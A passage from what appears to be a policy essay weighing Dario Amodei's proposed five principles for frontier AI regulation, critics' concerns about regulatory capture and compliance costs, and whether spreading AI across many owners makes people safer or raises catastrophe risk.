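Outside evaluators could discover what customers and voters can't see, such as a powerful model that a company uses only for itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes an American law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a broader policy of pacing progress. He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

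Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the regulation proposed by Anthropic's CEO. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they begin training it, when they start using it internally and when they release it. Authorities could block training, internal use or release. Evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. The law would set a minimum that states could exceed in many areas. Companies that followed it could still be liable for harm caused by carelessness.

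The waiting period could limit the leverage an owner gains from a lead of a few months, which the other measures hardly affect. By slowing progress, it would make that lead worth less and give followers more time to copy what the leader had done.

The rule could also help rivals it doesn't bind. If it delayed every new model by a full 75 days, and American companies produced two generations a year, they would lose five months a year to foreign competitors. Amodei himself says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The effective delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with older models, and Amodei wants to keep chip export controls to protect the lead. But an autocracy overtaking the democracies is one of nonplus's two largest routes, so even a moderate delay is a real drawback.

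Critics say the rules would protect the companies that already lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who argues that only large AI companies can afford the lawyers and that those companies would end up writing the rules. He adds that Amodei says much about controlling AI but doesn't discuss how to control the officials who could switch it off.

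An opinion article on the conservative site Hot Air goes further and claims that Anthropic and its associates funded or built most of the organisations that could do the evaluating. It also relays a claim that draft legislation circulated by Anthropic would cover any model trained with at least $10^{25}$ calculations. According to the article, today's frontier models use about $10^{27}$. The article is openly hostile to Amodei and offers little evidence for its claims about the evaluators.

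If complying with the rules cost $20 million a year, that would be 40% of revenue for a start-up with $50 million in revenue, but only 0.04% for a company with $50 billion. Raising the training-compute threshold at which the rules apply to $10^{27}$ operations would exempt most small companies, though efficient training methods might then allow dangerous models to be trained below the threshold.

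Amodei has a stake in Anthropic, but that doesn't make him wrong. Lawfare, writing about an earlier essay, recommended taking his views seriously but with healthy scepticism because of that stake. The rules would bind Anthropic too, and it has already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Critics suspect that the model was just late. People outside the company can't check the reason for the delay, which is an argument for evaluators whom Anthropic neither pays nor chooses.

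Inspection can also fail when the inspectors are unbiased. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the principles but worries that companies could easily write risk reports that satisfy the law and reveal little. He says AI companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Federal Reserve supervisors saw many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems but did not make it fix them in time. When the bank failed in March 2023, they had 31 open findings against it.

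Giving officials the power to block a model would address that weakness, but it would also give them leverage over every company that needed their approval. The clear legal procedure that Amodei requires would limit that leverage, as would a right to appeal to a court. The current American arrangement gives officials too little power. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the White House accord of September 2026 leaves audits to the companies' own boards and lets no public authority punish anyone.

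A stronger law may soon have a chance of passing. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and that their leaders have called for AI legislation. But President Trump has dismissed such calls, and Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override a veto.

### Does spreading AI make people safer?

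Nearly every measure that weakens a single owner gives somebody else more AI. Cotra acknowledges that keeping several companies at the same level makes it harder to keep AI under human control, because a tighter race leaves each company less time for safety work. Naam thinks concentration is the greater danger and wants AI to spread as widely as possible.

A simple calculation shows what they disagree about. In the earlier example of a worker who needs one machine, she gets $n/(n+1)$ of the gain if $n$ rival owners each have a suitable machine. Suppose each owner also has a 0.5% chance every year of causing a catastrophe with their machine, independently of the others.

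| Number of owners | Worker's share of the gain | Chance of a catastrophe in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 75% | 14% |
| 10 | 91% | 39% |
| 100 | 99% | 99% |

Adding the first few owners improves the worker's position the most, while the danger keeps growing as more are added. On these invented numbers, a handful of owners looks better than one or a hundred. The table leaves out what a single owner might do deliberately once nobody could resist, which could be as bad as any catastrophe in the last column.

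Naam would reject the assumption that each owner remains equally dangerous as AI spreads. He argues that broad access lets defenders secure their own systems and lets people use one company's AI to check another's. If this cut each owner's yearly risk to 0.05%, ten owners together would pose no more risk than one did before. He expects break-ins to get worse in the near term because attackers adapt faster, but thinks defenders will have the advantage in the long run. He notes that many current attackers trick closed commercial models into helping them, so keeping models closed doesn't prevent misuse.

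Naam compares AI to the printing press, which Pope Alexander VI tried to control in 1501 on the grounds that it could spread evil as well as good. It is a good reminder that people who want to restrict a technology often have something to lose from it. The comparison is less helpful for weapons, because defenders can patch software within days but can't make people immune to a new virus that quickly. Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

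Competition can also make companies careless. A company a year ahead of its rivals can spend six months on safety tests and still be first, while a company two months ahead can't. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial in such a close race. Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, around the time of that delay. However, a company with a long lead might not use it for safety, and nobody else could force it to.

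nonplus's estimates can't settle this, because they assume that AI systems already do what their controllers intend. They therefore leave out the harm that racing could cause by making such control less likely. Someone who doubts that companies will learn to control superintelligence has a stronger reason to accept fewer developers and a slower pace. Someone who thinks that problem is nearly solved should worry more about who gives the orders.

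Governments could avoid some of the conflict by spreading some abilities and restricting others. A hospital can have a model that reads scans and schedules operations without also getting one that designs viruses. Spreading the first kind of model as widely as possible, including as open weights, would remove much of an owner's power to withhold ordinary goods, while restricting the second kind would reduce the danger from misuse. This works less well for hacking, because a hospital looking for security flaws in its own systems needs roughly the same ability as a criminal trying to exploit them.

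Somebody would also have to decide which abilities were too dangerous to share. The leading company, if it decided, could declare its most profitable abilities dangerous and keep them, while the president could let friendly companies have them. Several independent licensing bodies, whose reasons courts could review, would be slower and would sometimes approve something harmful. But a company refused by one official would not have to do him a favour to get approval.
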